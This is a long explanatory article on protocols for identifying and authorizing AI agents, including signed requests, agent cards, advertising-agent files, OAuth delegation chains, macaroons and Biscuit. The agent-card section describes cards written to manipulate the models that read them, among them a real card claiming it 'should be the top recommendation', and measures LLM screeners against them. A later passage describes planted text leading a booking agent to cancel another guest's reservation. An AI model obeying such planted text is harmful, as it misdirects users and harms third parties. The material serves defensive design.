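Engineers at Cloudflare and Google have proposed a system in which an AI agent's operator signs each request the agent sends. It otherwise resembles the first version of ads.cert. The hotel in Lisbon could use it to find out which company's agent sent a booking.

### Signed web requests

Websites usually recognize automated visitors by their internet address or by the name they give. Any program can copy a name, and cloud providers reassign addresses between customers, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*. Web Bot Auth identifies visitors by signatures instead. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted it as a working draft on September 1, 2026.

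Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how it works. For the hotel, the steps would be:

1. The booking agent's operator creates a key pair and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own domain, booking.example.
2. The agent signs each request. The signature must cover at least the domain the agent is calling, the address of its own keys, and the times at which the signature was made and expires.
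3. The agent sends the signature along with a list of what it covers and the address of the keys.
4. The hotel fetches the public key over an encrypted connection and checks the signature. It can keep the key for later requests.

The hotel doesn't need to publish its own key, although it would with ads.cert 2.0. The draft also forbids the HMACs that ads.cert 2.0 uses.

A valid signature shows that someone with a key published at booking.example signed the covered parts of the request. As with ads.cert 2.0, it doesn't show that the signer is honest or that anyone authorized the booking. A fraudster can also move to a new domain when the hotel blocks the old one. Meunier and Major accept this because the protocol is for honest operators who want websites to recognize them.

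The minimum signature also covers very little of a booking. If it covers only the hotel's domain, anyone who obtains a copy can attach it to a different message to the same hotel until it expires. The draft recommends a limit of 24 hours, and Cloudflare suggests about a minute, according to Rijo. The dates and price of a reservation would normally be in the body of the request, which the signature covers only if the agent includes and signs a hash of it. The draft makes this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages. A hotel that wanted to protect the price would have to require the signed hash.

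If someone steals the private key, the operator can only remove the matching public key from its domain. Each website will continue to accept the stolen key until it refreshes its stored copy of the public key.

Web Bot Auth does not identify Ana. Meunier and Major leave delegation and user authentication out of the protocol and warn that a key tied to one person would let websites track that person. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes the result as servers that can identify intermediaries but not users. Some operators also share one key among many customers. Amazon's agent service signs browser traffic with a single service key, although Amazon plans to offer keys for individual customers. With a shared key, the hotel could not tell from the key alone which customer an agent was acting for, just as an ad buyer cannot tell which seller is behind a pooled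 seller ID.

A Hashed User ID may help with this. It lets a website act against one account behind a shared agent, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*. It helps only if whoever assigns the IDs does so honestly.

### Agent cards

An agent that delegates work to another agent needs to identify it. In A2A, operators describe their agents in *agent cards*, which are files at a fixed path on their domains. Ana's travel agent might find the booking agent's card at booking.example/.well-known/agent-card.json.

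An A2A agent card gives the agent's name, a description, a list of skills and the address for sending it tasks. It can optionally name the company behind the agent, specify how callers must authenticate themselves, and include digital signatures. Because operators choose whether to sign, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says A2A provides baseline assurance rather than a guarantee.

The encrypted connection shows the travel agent that the card came from booking.example, and a signature can show that nobody has altered it. Neither shows that the card's description is true, as Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) point out in *We Have All the Cards*.

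False descriptions are a bigger risk in agent cards than in ads.txt files because language models read the cards. A buying platform only compares the account numbers in an ads.txt file, so a sentence praising the seller would have no effect. In a card, the same sentence might lead the model to choose that agent. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found a real attempt at this on emc2ai.io, where the card for an agent called Einstein included the claim that it "should be the top recommendation" for certain cryptocurrency tools.

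A search of 36.1 million domains found 310 valid cards, including this one. Two reviewers classified 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and only the Einstein card as malicious. The reviewers judged only the cards' text, so the figures don't show how many agents did what their cards promised.

One defense is to have a separate language model without tool access read each card first. To test this, the researchers inserted ten kinds of manipulation into copies of 60 benign cards. The best of nine models, GPT-5.5, caught 97% of the 600 altered cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals. On the 310 real cards, it caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious ones but also flagged 14 benign ones, so more than a third of its warnings were false. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged 46% of the benign cards.

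### Text files with rules for agents

Websites can also publish rules for the agents that visit them. The oldest file for this purpose is robots.txt, in which a site asks named programs to stay away from certain pages. Chowdhury (2026), in *terms.txt*, notes that robots.txt has no way to verify a program's name and that nothing enforces its rules. Newer files such as llms.txt and ai.txt are also only requests.

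Chowdhury proposes a file that lists permitted purposes and prices for each part of a site, and combines it with Web Bot Auth. An agent would sign a statement of its purpose and, where necessary, present a token showing that a user had delegated access to it. The site could refuse any request that didn't meet its terms. In Chowdhury's prototype, the checks took less than a millisecond per request. An agent could still sign a false purpose, and the signature would only give the site evidence to use against the operator if someone discovered the lie.

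### What adagents.json adds to ads.txt

In October 2025 six companies, including Scope3, Yahoo and PubMatic, launched the Ad Context Protocol (AdCP), which lets AI agents buy and manage advertising. Its counterpart to ads.txt is a file called adagents.json, in which a publisher lists the agents that may sell its ad space.

Brian O'Kelley, Scope3's chief executive, argued for the new file in March 2026. According to PPC Land, he said that ads.txt shows whether a publisher has authorized a seller, but not for which ad positions, countries or dates. A streaming service, for example, may let one company sell its main video ads and another sell them only in certain countries.

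An entry for the invented newspaper from earlier might look like this:

```
{
  "url": "https://sales.example",
  "authorized_for": "Homepage video ads",
  "authorization_type": "property_ids",
  "property_ids": ["news_site"],
  "placement_ids": ["hero_video"],
  "delegation_type": "delegated",
  "countries": ["US", "CA"],
  "effective_until": "2026-12-31T23:59:59Z"
}
```

The newspaper defines `news_site` and `hero_video` elsewhere in the file. A *placement* is an ad position that the publisher gives a permanent name. The entry lets the agent at sales.example sell the homepage video position in the United States and Canada until the end of the year.

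The delegation type replaces the DIRECT and RESELLER labels in ads.txt. Sulvo's *adagents.json*, a help page from a company that sells ads for publishers, explains the three options:

- `direct` means that buyers can treat the agent as a direct route to the publisher.
- `delegated` means that the agent sells on the publisher's behalf.
- `ad_network` means that the agent sells the space as part of a network or package.

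A buyer's agent downloads the file from the newspaper's website and contacts the sales agent at the address listed there, which makes simple domain spoofing harder. The newspaper can also list the agent's public keys so the buyer can check signed replies.

| Weakness of ads.txt | In adagents.json |
|---|---|
| A listed seller can sell any part of the site | The publisher can limit an agent to certain placements and countries |
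| Old lines stay valid until someone deletes them | The publisher can set an end date |
| Nothing ties an offer to the listed seller | The buyer contacts the listed address and may be able to check a signature |
| Publishers can label sellers wrongly | Remains, with three labels instead of two |
| A listed seller can offer other sites' space under the publisher's name | Remains |
| The list has no effect if buyers don't check it | Remains |

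The 404bot scheme could therefore work here too. A dishonest agent with permission to sell `hero_video` could show the ads somewhere else. If it signed its replies, the buyer would have evidence of what the agent had promised, but would still need to find out where the ads ran.

Publishers may also fill in the new file as carelessly as they did ads.txt. Sulvo offers a tool that generates the file with Sulvo's own sales agent already authorized. This is convenient for a small publisher, but resellers also supplied ready-made lines for ads.txt, and some of those appear to have been mislabeled.

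The extra detail is useful only if buyers' software reads it. AdCP publishes a function that checks whether the file authorizes an agent. It compares the agent's address and, optionally, the website or app, but not the placement, country, dates or signature. If an entry has no list called `properties`, the function treats the agent as authorized for everything. The sample entry above uses `property_ids` instead, as O'Kelley's examples do, so the function would ignore that entry's limits. The code may be older than the current file format, and buyers can add their own checks. But buying platforms enforced only the easiest test for the SupplyChain object, and the same could happen here.

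Publishers have less reason to adopt adagents.json than they had to adopt ads.txt, which a large buyer enforced. According to Sulvo, a missing adagents.json file doesn't affect ordinary ad auctions, and only buyers' agents that follow AdCP will skip the publisher. Publishers also have to keep their ads.txt files.

A similar file could cover part of the chain between Ana and the hotel. The travel company could list the booking agents that may act for it, with countries and end dates, and the hotel could look them up. The file wouldn't let the hotel check the first hop, from Ana to her assistant.

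### The IAB Tech Lab Agent Registry

IAB Tech Lab opened a central registry of advertising agents in March 2026 as part of its Agentic Advertising Management Protocols (AAMP). To register an agent, a company must give a name, a primary domain and the address of the agent's server. The legal name of the company is optional. PPC Land (2026) describes three checks:

| Check | What the company has to do | What a liar could still do |
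|---|---|---|
| Domain | Put a code from the registry in the domain's DNS record, which only someone who controls the domain can change | Register a domain that resembles a well-known company's |
| Privacy-framework ID | Give its ID from the industry's system for passing on visitors' privacy choices | Leave the field empty, or register with a real company and then misuse data |
| Endpoint | Run a working server at the listed address | Run software that doesn't match the description |

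In the registry's sample reply to a new registration, the server check has passed and the other two checks are pending. A listing alone may mean only that a server responded, so a buyer would need to see which checks an agent has passed.

On March 11, 2026, the registry had ten entries, all MCP servers, from eight companies and IAB Tech Lab. PPC Land reports that a company's domain, legal identity and privacy ID must match before the registry approves an entry, but only PubMatic's entry showed a privacy ID. The registry either did not apply the rule to the other entries or did not display their IDs.

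A registry's advantage over files on separate websites is that its operator can remove a dishonest agent for everyone at once. However, the operator would have to investigate complaints, and the exchanges' record with misinformation sites shows that companies often don't remove bad accounts even when they can.

### Two competing standards

AdCP's backers argue that the industry needs a new model for advertising agents. O'Kelley warned that a standard extended in small steps "accumulates vague labels faster than it accumulates clarity." Neal Richter, now at Amazon, replied that the designers of ads.txt had considered O'Kelley's questions about which ad space a seller may offer. O'Kelley wrote that the early preference was to keep the file simple and extend it later, and he invited Richter to join AdCP's working group.

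IAB Tech Lab wants to build on the standards that advertising companies already use. When AdCP launched, its chief executive, Anthony Katsur, was concerned that competing protocols would fragment the market. Katsur later had to clear up confusion about IAB Tech Lab's own projects, according to MediaPost's *IAB Tech Lab's Katsur 'Clears The Air' On Agentic Mission*. One of those projects, the Agentic Real-Time Framework, covers only how agents run inside advertising systems. The registry is meant to be the "trust layer" for the whole program.

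In January 2026 some advertising veterans argued that the two efforts did different jobs because AdCP managed a whole portfolio of ad purchases and the older standards handled individual auctions. That argument has since weakened. Shailley Singh, IAB Tech Lab's chief operating officer, found that the standards overlap on 13 functions, as Rijo (2026) reports in *AAMP and AdCP overlap on 13 functions, IAB Tech Lab COO says*. Singh also called most of seven published claims about them incorrect. In September IAB Tech Lab (2026) announced AAMP 3.0, which covers everything from a buyer's request for proposals to the purchase.

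A buyer can use both systems to check an agent. The publisher's file shows whether the agent may sell the space, and the registry helps to identify the company that runs it. PubMatic and Optable, two of AdCP's founding members, also appear in the registry. Companies may have to maintain overlapping records for both standards, and many already fail to keep their ads.txt and sellers.json files accurate.

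### How many agents and servers use authentication

The best figures are for MCP servers. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, used two search engines for internet-connected devices to find possible servers, then contacted each one. They confirmed 7,973 live servers in a study dated May 2026:

| What the server requires from callers | Servers | Share |
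|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the open servers that the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, so the 40.55% figure overstates how many important services are unprotected. But one was a company's customer database, which let anyone look up more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

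Authentication was often faulty where it existed. The researchers tested 119 of the servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. Almost all (96.6%) had flaws in how they automatically register new programs. The sample was not random, because the researchers chose servers that allowed automatic registration and that outsiders could test, which excluded 316 behind strict company access controls. Of the 119, 81 used the caller's permission to reach another company's service, so a flaw in the server could expose an account at that service.

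There is no comparable figure for A2A agents. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found about one valid card per 116,000 domains, but did not report how many cards were signed or required callers to authenticate. The true number of agents is probably higher, since they checked only one fixed address per domain and discarded cards missing any field required by A2A version 1.0.

Several large companies have begun to use Web Bot Auth. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, and Visa and Mastercard have built payment protocols on the same foundation. Google signs only some of its agent's requests and advises websites to keep checking internet addresses by default. According to the security company DataDome, Meta began signing requests from its Muse assistant around October 12, 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*). DataDome saw signatures on a "relatively small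 number" of Meta's requests but gave no percentage. It sells other methods of detecting bots, so it has an interest in saying that signatures aren't enough. Still, as with ads.cert, a hotel can't yet reject every unsigned request without losing honest customers. Meunier and Major also warn that a missing signature is not evidence of anything about the sender.

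## Tokens that name each agent in the chain

With a signed request, the hotel knows which company runs the booking agent, but not whether Ana gave the agent the task. OAuth can fill this gap because its tokens can name both a user and the program acting for that user.

### From Ana's approval to the booking agent

OAuth involves a user, a program, the service that the program will use, and an *authorization server*, which issues tokens that the service accepts. The program sends the user to the authorization server, usually in a web browser. The user logs in there, which keeps the password from the program, and approves certain kinds of access, called *scopes*. The server then issues a token, which the program presents to the service. The service verifies the token by checking the server's signature on it or by querying the server.

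This works well for one program. But if Ana's assistant simply handed its token to the travel agent, the next service might not be able to tell the two apart. With token exchange, which Jones and colleagues define in the standard RFC 8693, each agent gets a token of its own:

1. The assistant sends the travel agent the task along with its own token.
2. The travel agent sends the authorization server that token, a second token that proves its own identity, and the name of the service it wants to call.
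3. The server checks both tokens against its rules. It then issues a new token with Ana as the user and the travel agent as the current actor.
4. The travel agent presents the new token to the booking agent, which makes its own exchange before it calls the hotel.

Suppose for now that all the companies use the same authorization server. In simplified form, the tokens would look like this:

```
Held by the assistant:
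{ "sub": "ana", "limit_eur": 600,
  "act": {"sub": "assistant.example"} }

Held by the travel agent:
{ "sub": "ana", "limit_eur": 600,
  "act": {"sub": "travel.example",
    "act": {"sub": "assistant.example"}} }

Held by the booking agent and shown to the hotel:
{ "sub": "ana", "limit_eur": 600,
  "act": {"sub": "booking.example",
    "act": {"sub": "travel.example",
      "act": {"sub": "assistant.example"}}} }
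```

The top-level `sub` field names the user, and the outermost `act` field names the current actor, with earlier actors nested inside it. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the first token would normally name the assistant in a `client_id` field. The price limit is also a simplification, because an ordinary scope is just a label such as "book hotels", but NIST points to an extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that allows more detailed permissions.

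The hotel can now refuse a booking for 900 euros. It can also tell Ana's bookings from those of the booking agent's other customers, which it couldn't do with a shared credential alone. Both checks depend on the authorization server, which wrote every field in the token.

### What the nested record leaves out

Under RFC 8693, the hotel must base its decision only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the earlier actors are "informational only" and that the standard doesn't define how to preserve or validate the path from one exchange to the next. Even if the hotel had caught travel.example cheating customers, the standard wouldn't let it reject a booking for listing travel.example as an earlier actor. Google's ad buying platform, by contrast, checks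 every seller in the SupplyChain object.

The restriction makes sense because the nested record is weak evidence. The authorization server writes it alone, and neither the assistant nor the travel agent signs anything to confirm that it passed on the task. The standard also doesn't require the server to check that the two tokens it receives in an exchange belong to the same task. A server that skips this check could add an agent to a chain that the agent had no part in.

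The missing signatures are one of three gaps that *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is meant to close. The second is that the token contains only the final permission. If the server let the travel agent raise Ana's limit from 600 to 900 euros, the hotel would see 900 and couldn't tell that the limit had changed. The third is that the server has no standard way to pause an exchange and ask Ana whether another agent may be involved.

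### A signed entry for each handoff

Liu and colleagues, who work for Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, propose adding a list called `delegation_chain` to the token. They also have the assistant, rather than the travel agent, ask the server for the new token and name the travel agent as the recipient. Before signing the new token, the server must confirm that the assistant's token is valid and allows delegation, that the travel agent is genuine, and that the new scope is no wider than the old one.

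Each handoff between agents adds an entry with these fields:

| Field | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| `delegator_id` | The agent that passes on the task | Required |
| `delegatee_id` | The agent that receives it | Required |
| `delegation_timestamp` | The time of the authorization | Required |
| `scope`, `delegated_policy` | The limits that apply to this handoff | Optional |
| `operation_summary` | A description for human readers | Optional |
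| `root_evidence_ref` | A reference to the user's original consent | Required in some cases |
| `delegator_signature` | The signature of the agent that passes on the task | Recommended |
| `as_signature` | The authorization server's signature | Required |

The hotel would receive a token like this one, again simplified:

```
{ "sub": "ana",
  "act": {"sub": "booking.example"},
  "delegation_chain": [
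    { "delegator_id": "travel.example",
      "delegatee_id": "booking.example",
      "delegated_policy": "one hotel booking, at most 600 EUR",
      "delegator_signature": "(travel agent)",
      "as_signature": "(server)" },
    { "delegator_id": "assistant.example",
      "delegatee_id": "travel.example",
      "delegated_policy": "travel bookings, at most 600 EUR",
      "delegator_signature": "(assistant)",
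      "as_signature": "(server)" }
  ] }
```

The newest entry comes first. The hotel then makes several checks:

1. The server's signatures on the whole token and on each entry are valid, and so are any signatures from the agents.
2. The entries connect. The agent that received the task in one handoff is the agent that passed it on in the next, and the last recipient is both the current actor and the program now calling the hotel.
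3. The times are in order, and nobody has revoked any of the agents' identities.
4. The limits never grow from one handoff to the next, and they cover this booking.
5. Ana's original authorization is still valid. The hotel can ask the server about this or rely on the server's signature.

The travel agent can't remove the assistant's entry, because the server's signature covers the whole list. The SupplyChain object has no such protection. If the agents sign too, the travel agent can't later deny that it hired the booking agent, and an attacker who takes over the server can't invent a handoff without also having an agent's key.

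### Where the signed chain is still weak

The draft is a first version, and its formula for the second check is wrong. The formula compares the agent that passed on the task in an older entry with the agent that received it in the next newer one. For Ana's booking, it would compare assistant.example with booking.example, so the hotel would reject a valid chain. The example in the draft's appendix would fail the same way.

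Checking that limits never grow is difficult for a more basic reason. Two numbers are easy to compare, but comparing two sets of rules written in a policy language may be impractical or, in general, impossible. In those cases, Liu and colleagues let the hotel trust that the server made the comparison. One of their examples shows how easily a mistake could get through. The first agent is permitted only shopping cart operations but gives the next agent permission to check the inventory, which a strict comparison would reject.

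The fields that describe the limits are also optional. In the simplest version of the draft, the entries contain no scope or policy, so only the token's final scope is visible. The hotel then knows which agents took part, but still can't see whether Ana's limit used to be lower.

The agents' signatures are meant to protect against a dishonest server, but the signed fields don't include the user's name. Such a server could take an entry that the assistant had signed for another customer and put it in Ana's token, provided the times fit. The hotel could detect the switch by looking up the entry's reference to the original consent, but only if the entry includes one.

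Ana signs nothing, and her approval of the assistant has no entry in the chain. The evidence of her approval is a record that the server signs. In the draft's full example, a user approved the sentence "Allow shopping assistant to manage cart," and a note in the token explains that the agent took this to include inventory operations. Even if every later entry is narrower than the one before, the chain can still depend on a broad reading of what the user approved.

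The server can ask the user to approve a handoff. Liu and colleagues recommend this when an agent is new to the user, the task is risky (such as a financial transaction), or the handoff crosses a company boundary. Ana's booking could meet all these conditions at both handoffs, so she might get two more requests after giving the assistant the task. NIST warns of "consent fatigue", in which people click "allow" without reading to keep a task moving. Ana could avoid the extra requests by approving a class of handoffs in advance, but then she would have less control over which agents took part.

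The chain also omits any agent that never gets its own token. If the booking agent used a subcontractor to choose the room and then made the reservation itself, the hotel would see only the booking agent. Former ad resellers used a similar gap when they began running auctions for publishers without taking payment.

Length is less of a problem. Each entry adds about 500 to 1,000 bytes, so five entries could take up to 5 of the 8 kilobytes that many web servers allow for headers. Liu and colleagues recommend a default maximum of five hops, and Ana's token has only two entries. For longer chains, the token could contain a link to a copy on the authorization server, but the hotel would have to fetch it.

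### When the companies don't share a server

Ana's assistant, the travel agent and the hotel would probably not all use the same authorization server. Liu and colleagues describe how a task could move from one server to another:

1. The assistant asks its own company's server for a signed grant addressed to the travel company's server.
2. It gives the grant to the travel agent, which presents it to the travel company's server.
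3. The second server checks the grant and the chain inside it, then issues its own token with the chain included.

The second server can check the grant only if it already trusts the first server's signing key. With 50 assistant companies and 2,000 travel companies, a separate agreement for every pair would mean 100,000 in total. A shared trust framework could reduce that number, but someone would have to run it and decide who may join.

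Liu and colleagues also give two accounts of what the hotel receives. In one, each entry keeps the signature of the server that issued it, so the hotel needs to know and trust every server in the chain. In the other, each new server re-signs the earlier entries. This is easier for the hotel, but it must then rely on the last server for what earlier servers approved, unless the agents also signed their entries.

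In *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, Reece (2026) separates two problems with trust between strangers. The hotel has to obtain the other company's public key, and it has to know that the key belongs to the company it thinks it is dealing with. Companies can solve the first problem by publishing their keys. No protocol can entirely solve the second, because someone has to connect the key to a real company at first contact. Ads.cert had the same limit. Once the hotel has made that connection, it can use the old key to verify a new one.

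Reece wants a token that the hotel can check without contacting the assistant company's server, because contacting it for every booking would add a delay and stop bookings whenever the server was down. It would also show the company when and where Ana used her permission.

Reece also requires that an action be allowed only if both the agent's permission and the user's own rights cover it. Suppose the booking agent may cancel reservations, and planted text causes it to cancel one that belongs to another guest, Bruno. A hotel that checks only the agent's permission will accept the request. Giving the agent all of Ana's rights would protect Bruno, but anyone who took over the agent could then do everything Ana can. Requiring both works only if no intermediary can change the user's name along the way.

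Even a perfect token would not show that Ana's permission governed the booking. Reece notes that an agent may have another means of access, such as the user's password. The booking agent has a contract with the hotel and can already make reservations without Ana's token. To prevent this, the hotel would have to refuse bookings without a token, which is as hard as refusing unsigned requests.

Reece also wants some permissions to be conditional on a person approving the specific action, and wants no intermediary to be able to remove that condition. Two projects, EMILIA and OASNT, reported that they could tie an approval to an exact action but could not carry the condition along the chain inside the token. Reece takes this as a sign that current token formats can't express it. That is plausible, since the projects have different designs, but OASNT's developer hadn't tried to carry the condition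 in the token. Reece also maintains a separate implementation and reports that it covers all ten listed requirements.

### Which proposals have official status

Most of this work consists of Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). A draft expires after six months unless its authors update it. An IETF working group that adopts a draft takes over the text and can still rewrite or abandon it.

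The WIMSE working group, which deals with the identity of software that runs across several systems, has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues. The draft's authors work for companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. By September 9, 2026, a working group version named draft-ietf-wimse-aims had replaced the original. AIMS stands for Agent Identity Management System, the authors' term for everything an organization needs to identify agents and control their access.

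AIMS explains how to combine existing standards without defining a new protocol. Each agent gets a unique identifier and short-lived credentials, and OAuth handles permissions. The language model must never have access to the credentials, so that planted text can't trick it into revealing them. AIMS also rules out relying on a confirmation button in the agent's own interface, because the authorization server has to approve the action.

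The July version adds little about chains like Ana's. It recommends token exchange and a separate draft for moving between authorization servers, but has only two sentences on agents that other agents call. At a June meeting, one participant had asked the authors to make sure they covered chains of several agents, according to the minutes, IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026).

Several individual drafts propose ways to improve the record of who acted. Prasad and colleagues define six ways to preserve the path, including options that disclose all of it, part of it or only the current actor. The options that disclose less would help companies that don't want to reveal their suppliers, but in advertising, confidential entries left buyers with chains they couldn't fully check. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to use the `act` field across different kinds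 of tokens. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) adapts AIMS for platforms that host many agents for each customer.

Flanagan (2026) explains in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* that two unrelated proposals are called AAuth. Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, wrote one, which is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, a standards body. Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White wrote the other, which would extend OAuth.

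| Proposal | Purpose | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RFC 8693 | Name the user and the current actor | Published standard |
| AIMS | Combine existing standards for agents | Draft adopted by the WIMSE group |
| Liu and colleagues | Add a signed entry for each handoff | Individual draft, expires December 8 |
| Prasad and colleagues | Preserve and check the path | Individual draft, June version expires December 17 |
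| McGuinness | Make the `act` field consistent | Individual draft, April version due to expire November 1 |
| Carleton | Apply AIMS to hosting platforms | Individual draft, expires February 4, 2027 |
| Reece | List requirements for use between companies | Individual draft, expires March 4, 2027 |
| AAuth (Hardt) | Authorize agents | Input to OpenID Foundation work |
| AAuth (Rosenberg and White) | Extend OAuth for agents | Proposal |

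NIST is working on guidance rather than a protocol. Its post of August 27, 2026 drew on comments about the concept paper by Booth and colleagues and promised a follow-up on design principles. Booth and three co-authors published that follow-up, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), on October 27 as the second post in the series.

### Extending OAuth or replacing it

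At the June meeting, Pieter Kasselman argued for extending OAuth. He said that "AI is software" and that engineers, who are not starting from scratch, tend to invent new protocols for AI when existing ones would do. His co-author Brian Campbell added that OAuth looks simple but has many security edge cases, which the designers of a new protocol might have to rediscover. NIST takes a similar view. Many of the risks it describes come from shared passwords and long-lived keys, and existing standards offer better options.

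On the other side, Reece argues that systems like OAuth generally assume a small, fixed number of hops and a service that can reach the authorization server. Neither assumption fits Ana's booking well. Extensions can also become a problem, because Liu, Prasad, McGuinness and their co-authors propose different ways to improve the same record, and a hotel might have to support several of them. Yaron Sheffer, who supported the WIMSE work, said the AIMS draft felt like a "shopping list of standards" and that it was unclear how the OAuth and WIMSE parts fit together.

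The company Hushmesh argued in a comment on NIST's August post that agents need a new foundation. Today, anyone who relies on an agent also relies on its operator's staff, servers and key management, and these dependencies add up along a chain. The concern is reasonable, although Hushmesh has a commercial interest because it is developing an alternative.

A new protocol would still have the problem of first contact. Its designers would also have to persuade companies to replace systems that work, which IAB Tech Lab failed to do with the first version of ads.cert. Reece lists the gaps in current systems but still wants a solution to work with the identity and messaging systems that agents already use.

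Extending OAuth therefore looks like the better choice inside a company, or among companies that share an authorization server and can insist on tokens. Among companies without those ties, compatibility may not be enough to bring about adoption. It wasn't enough for the second version of ads.cert, and hotels have little reason to refuse bookings that come without a token.

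## Credentials that can only lose authority

With token exchange, an authorization server has to approve every handoff and make sure the new permission is no wider than the old one. Other credentials let agents narrow a permission without contacting a server, and use cryptography to stop them from widening it again.

### The rule and the hotel booking

With these credentials, no party may pass on more authority than it received. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) applies this rule to the permitted actions and targets, numerical limits, expiry time and chain length. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) also applies it to conditions on the user, such as a minimum account age.

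Suppose each party can only add limits, and let Lᵢ be the set of requests that satisfy the limits added at handoff *i*. After three handoffs, the hotel may accept only requests in the intersection L₁ ∩ L₂ ∩ L₃. A request must therefore meet the lowest price limit and the earliest deadline, and use only options that appear on every list.

Ana's booking might go like this. The travel agent lowers the limit by 40 euros to leave room for its own fee:

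| Handoff | Limits added | What the credential now permits |
|---|---|---|
| Ana to the assistant | Hotels, at most 600 euros, before 18:00 | Any hotel booking up to 600 euros, before 18:00 |
| Assistant to the travel agent | Lisbon, three nights, before 16:00 | Three nights in Lisbon, up to 600 euros, before 16:00 |
| Travel agent to the booking agent | At most 560 euros, before 15:00 | Three nights in Lisbon, up to 560 euros, before 15:00 |

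At 14:30 the hotel can accept a booking for 540 euros but not one for 580. At 15:20 it has to refuse both. If the travel agent had written "at most 900 euros", Ana's limit of 600 would still apply, because a booking has to satisfy every limit in the credential.

Credentials that can only lose authority also avoid a problem with the signed delegation chain that Liu and colleagues proposed. In that chain, each handoff restates the permission, so someone has to compare two sets of rules, which is sometimes impossible. When parties can only add limits, the hotel only has to check one booking against each limit.

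### Macaroons

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, enforce the rule with a chain of HMACs. The service that will later accept the credential issues it, so suppose that Ana has an account with the hotel. The hotel has a secret key *K*, which it shares with nobody. It picks a random identifier *id* and gives Ana's phone the identifier and a code, *s*₀. The phone, the assistant and the travel agent then each add their limits from the table, *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃:

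```
s0 = HMAC(K,  id)      the hotel
s1 = HMAC(s0, c1)      Ana's phone
s2 = HMAC(s1, c2)      the assistant
s3 = HMAC(s2, c3)      the travel agent
```

Each code is the key for the next one. A party passes on the identifier, all the limits so far and only the newest code, so the booking agent receives *id*, *c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₃ and *s*₃.

The booking agent would need *s*₂ to remove the 560-euro limit or raise it to 900, and it can't work backwards from *s*₃ to get *s*₂. But it can add another limit using only *s*₃. When the booking arrives, the hotel starts from *K*, recomputes the codes in order and compares the last one with *s*₃. It then checks that the booking satisfies every limit.

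In the experiment by Donno and colleagues, a macaroon would have stopped the hospital's agent from raising the reimbursement limit, as long as the intermediaries didn't have *K*.

Only someone with *K* can check a macaroon, and anyone with *K* can also write one with any limits they like. This works for a single service that issues and checks its own credentials, but not for Ana, who hasn't chosen a hotel yet. If fifty hotels shared a key, they could forge one another's macaroons, and if each had its own key, she would need a macaroon from every hotel in advance.

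Macaroons can also require someone else's consent. Suppose the assistant wants Ana to approve the final booking:

1. The assistant picks a new random key. It encrypts one copy for Ana's phone, together with the condition "Ana approves", and another copy that only the hotel can recover. It adds both to the macaroon as a limit.
2. The booking agent finds a room and sends the encrypted condition to Ana's phone.
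3. If Ana agrees, the phone uses the new key to make a second macaroon. It can add limits of its own, such as the name of the hotel and a price of exactly 540 euros.
4. The booking agent presents both macaroons, and the hotel checks them together.

No intermediary can remove the condition. Reece wanted this property for human approvals and doubted that current token formats could express it.

### Chains that anyone can check

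Biscuit, a newer format, replaces the HMACs with public-key signatures. Docs.rs' *Crate biscuit_auth*, the documentation of a Biscuit software library, explains that each signature covers a block of content and the public key for the next block. Suppose Ana's phone has a root key pair, *sk*₀ and *pk*₀:

```
sig1 = Sign(sk0, c1 + pk1)      Ana's phone
sig2 = Sign(sk1, c2 + pk2)      the assistant
sig3 = Sign(sk2, c3 + pk3)      the travel agent
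```

The phone creates *sk*₁ and *pk*₁, signs *pk*₁ together with Ana's limits, and gives *sk*₁ to the assistant. The assistant creates *sk*₂ and *pk*₂, uses *sk*₁ to sign *pk*₂ together with its own limits, and gives the travel agent *sk*₂ but not *sk*₁. The travel agent does the same with the next pair.

The hotel checks the first signature with Ana's public key, which also confirms that *pk*₁ is genuine. It then uses *pk*₁ to check the second signature, and so on to the end of the chain. The hotel needs no secret to do this, so any hotel that knows Ana's public key can check the chain without being able to forge it.

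According to the source code on Hackage, a token that its holder can still narrow ends with the secret key for the next block. The booking agent can't remove the travel agent's limits because the shortened token would have to end with *sk*₂, which the booking agent never had. The booking agent can "seal" the token by replacing the last secret key with a signature, after which nobody can add a block. An unsealed token includes the key, so a thief who copies the token can use it.

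*Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021), from Clever Cloud, which created the format, says macaroons were also awkward because developers had to invent their own way to write and test limits. Biscuit provides a logic language for this. A token's first block lists its rights, and later blocks can add checks but not new rights. In the library's example, a 249-byte token gives access to several files, and adding a check that permits only reading one of them increases its size to 385 bytes.

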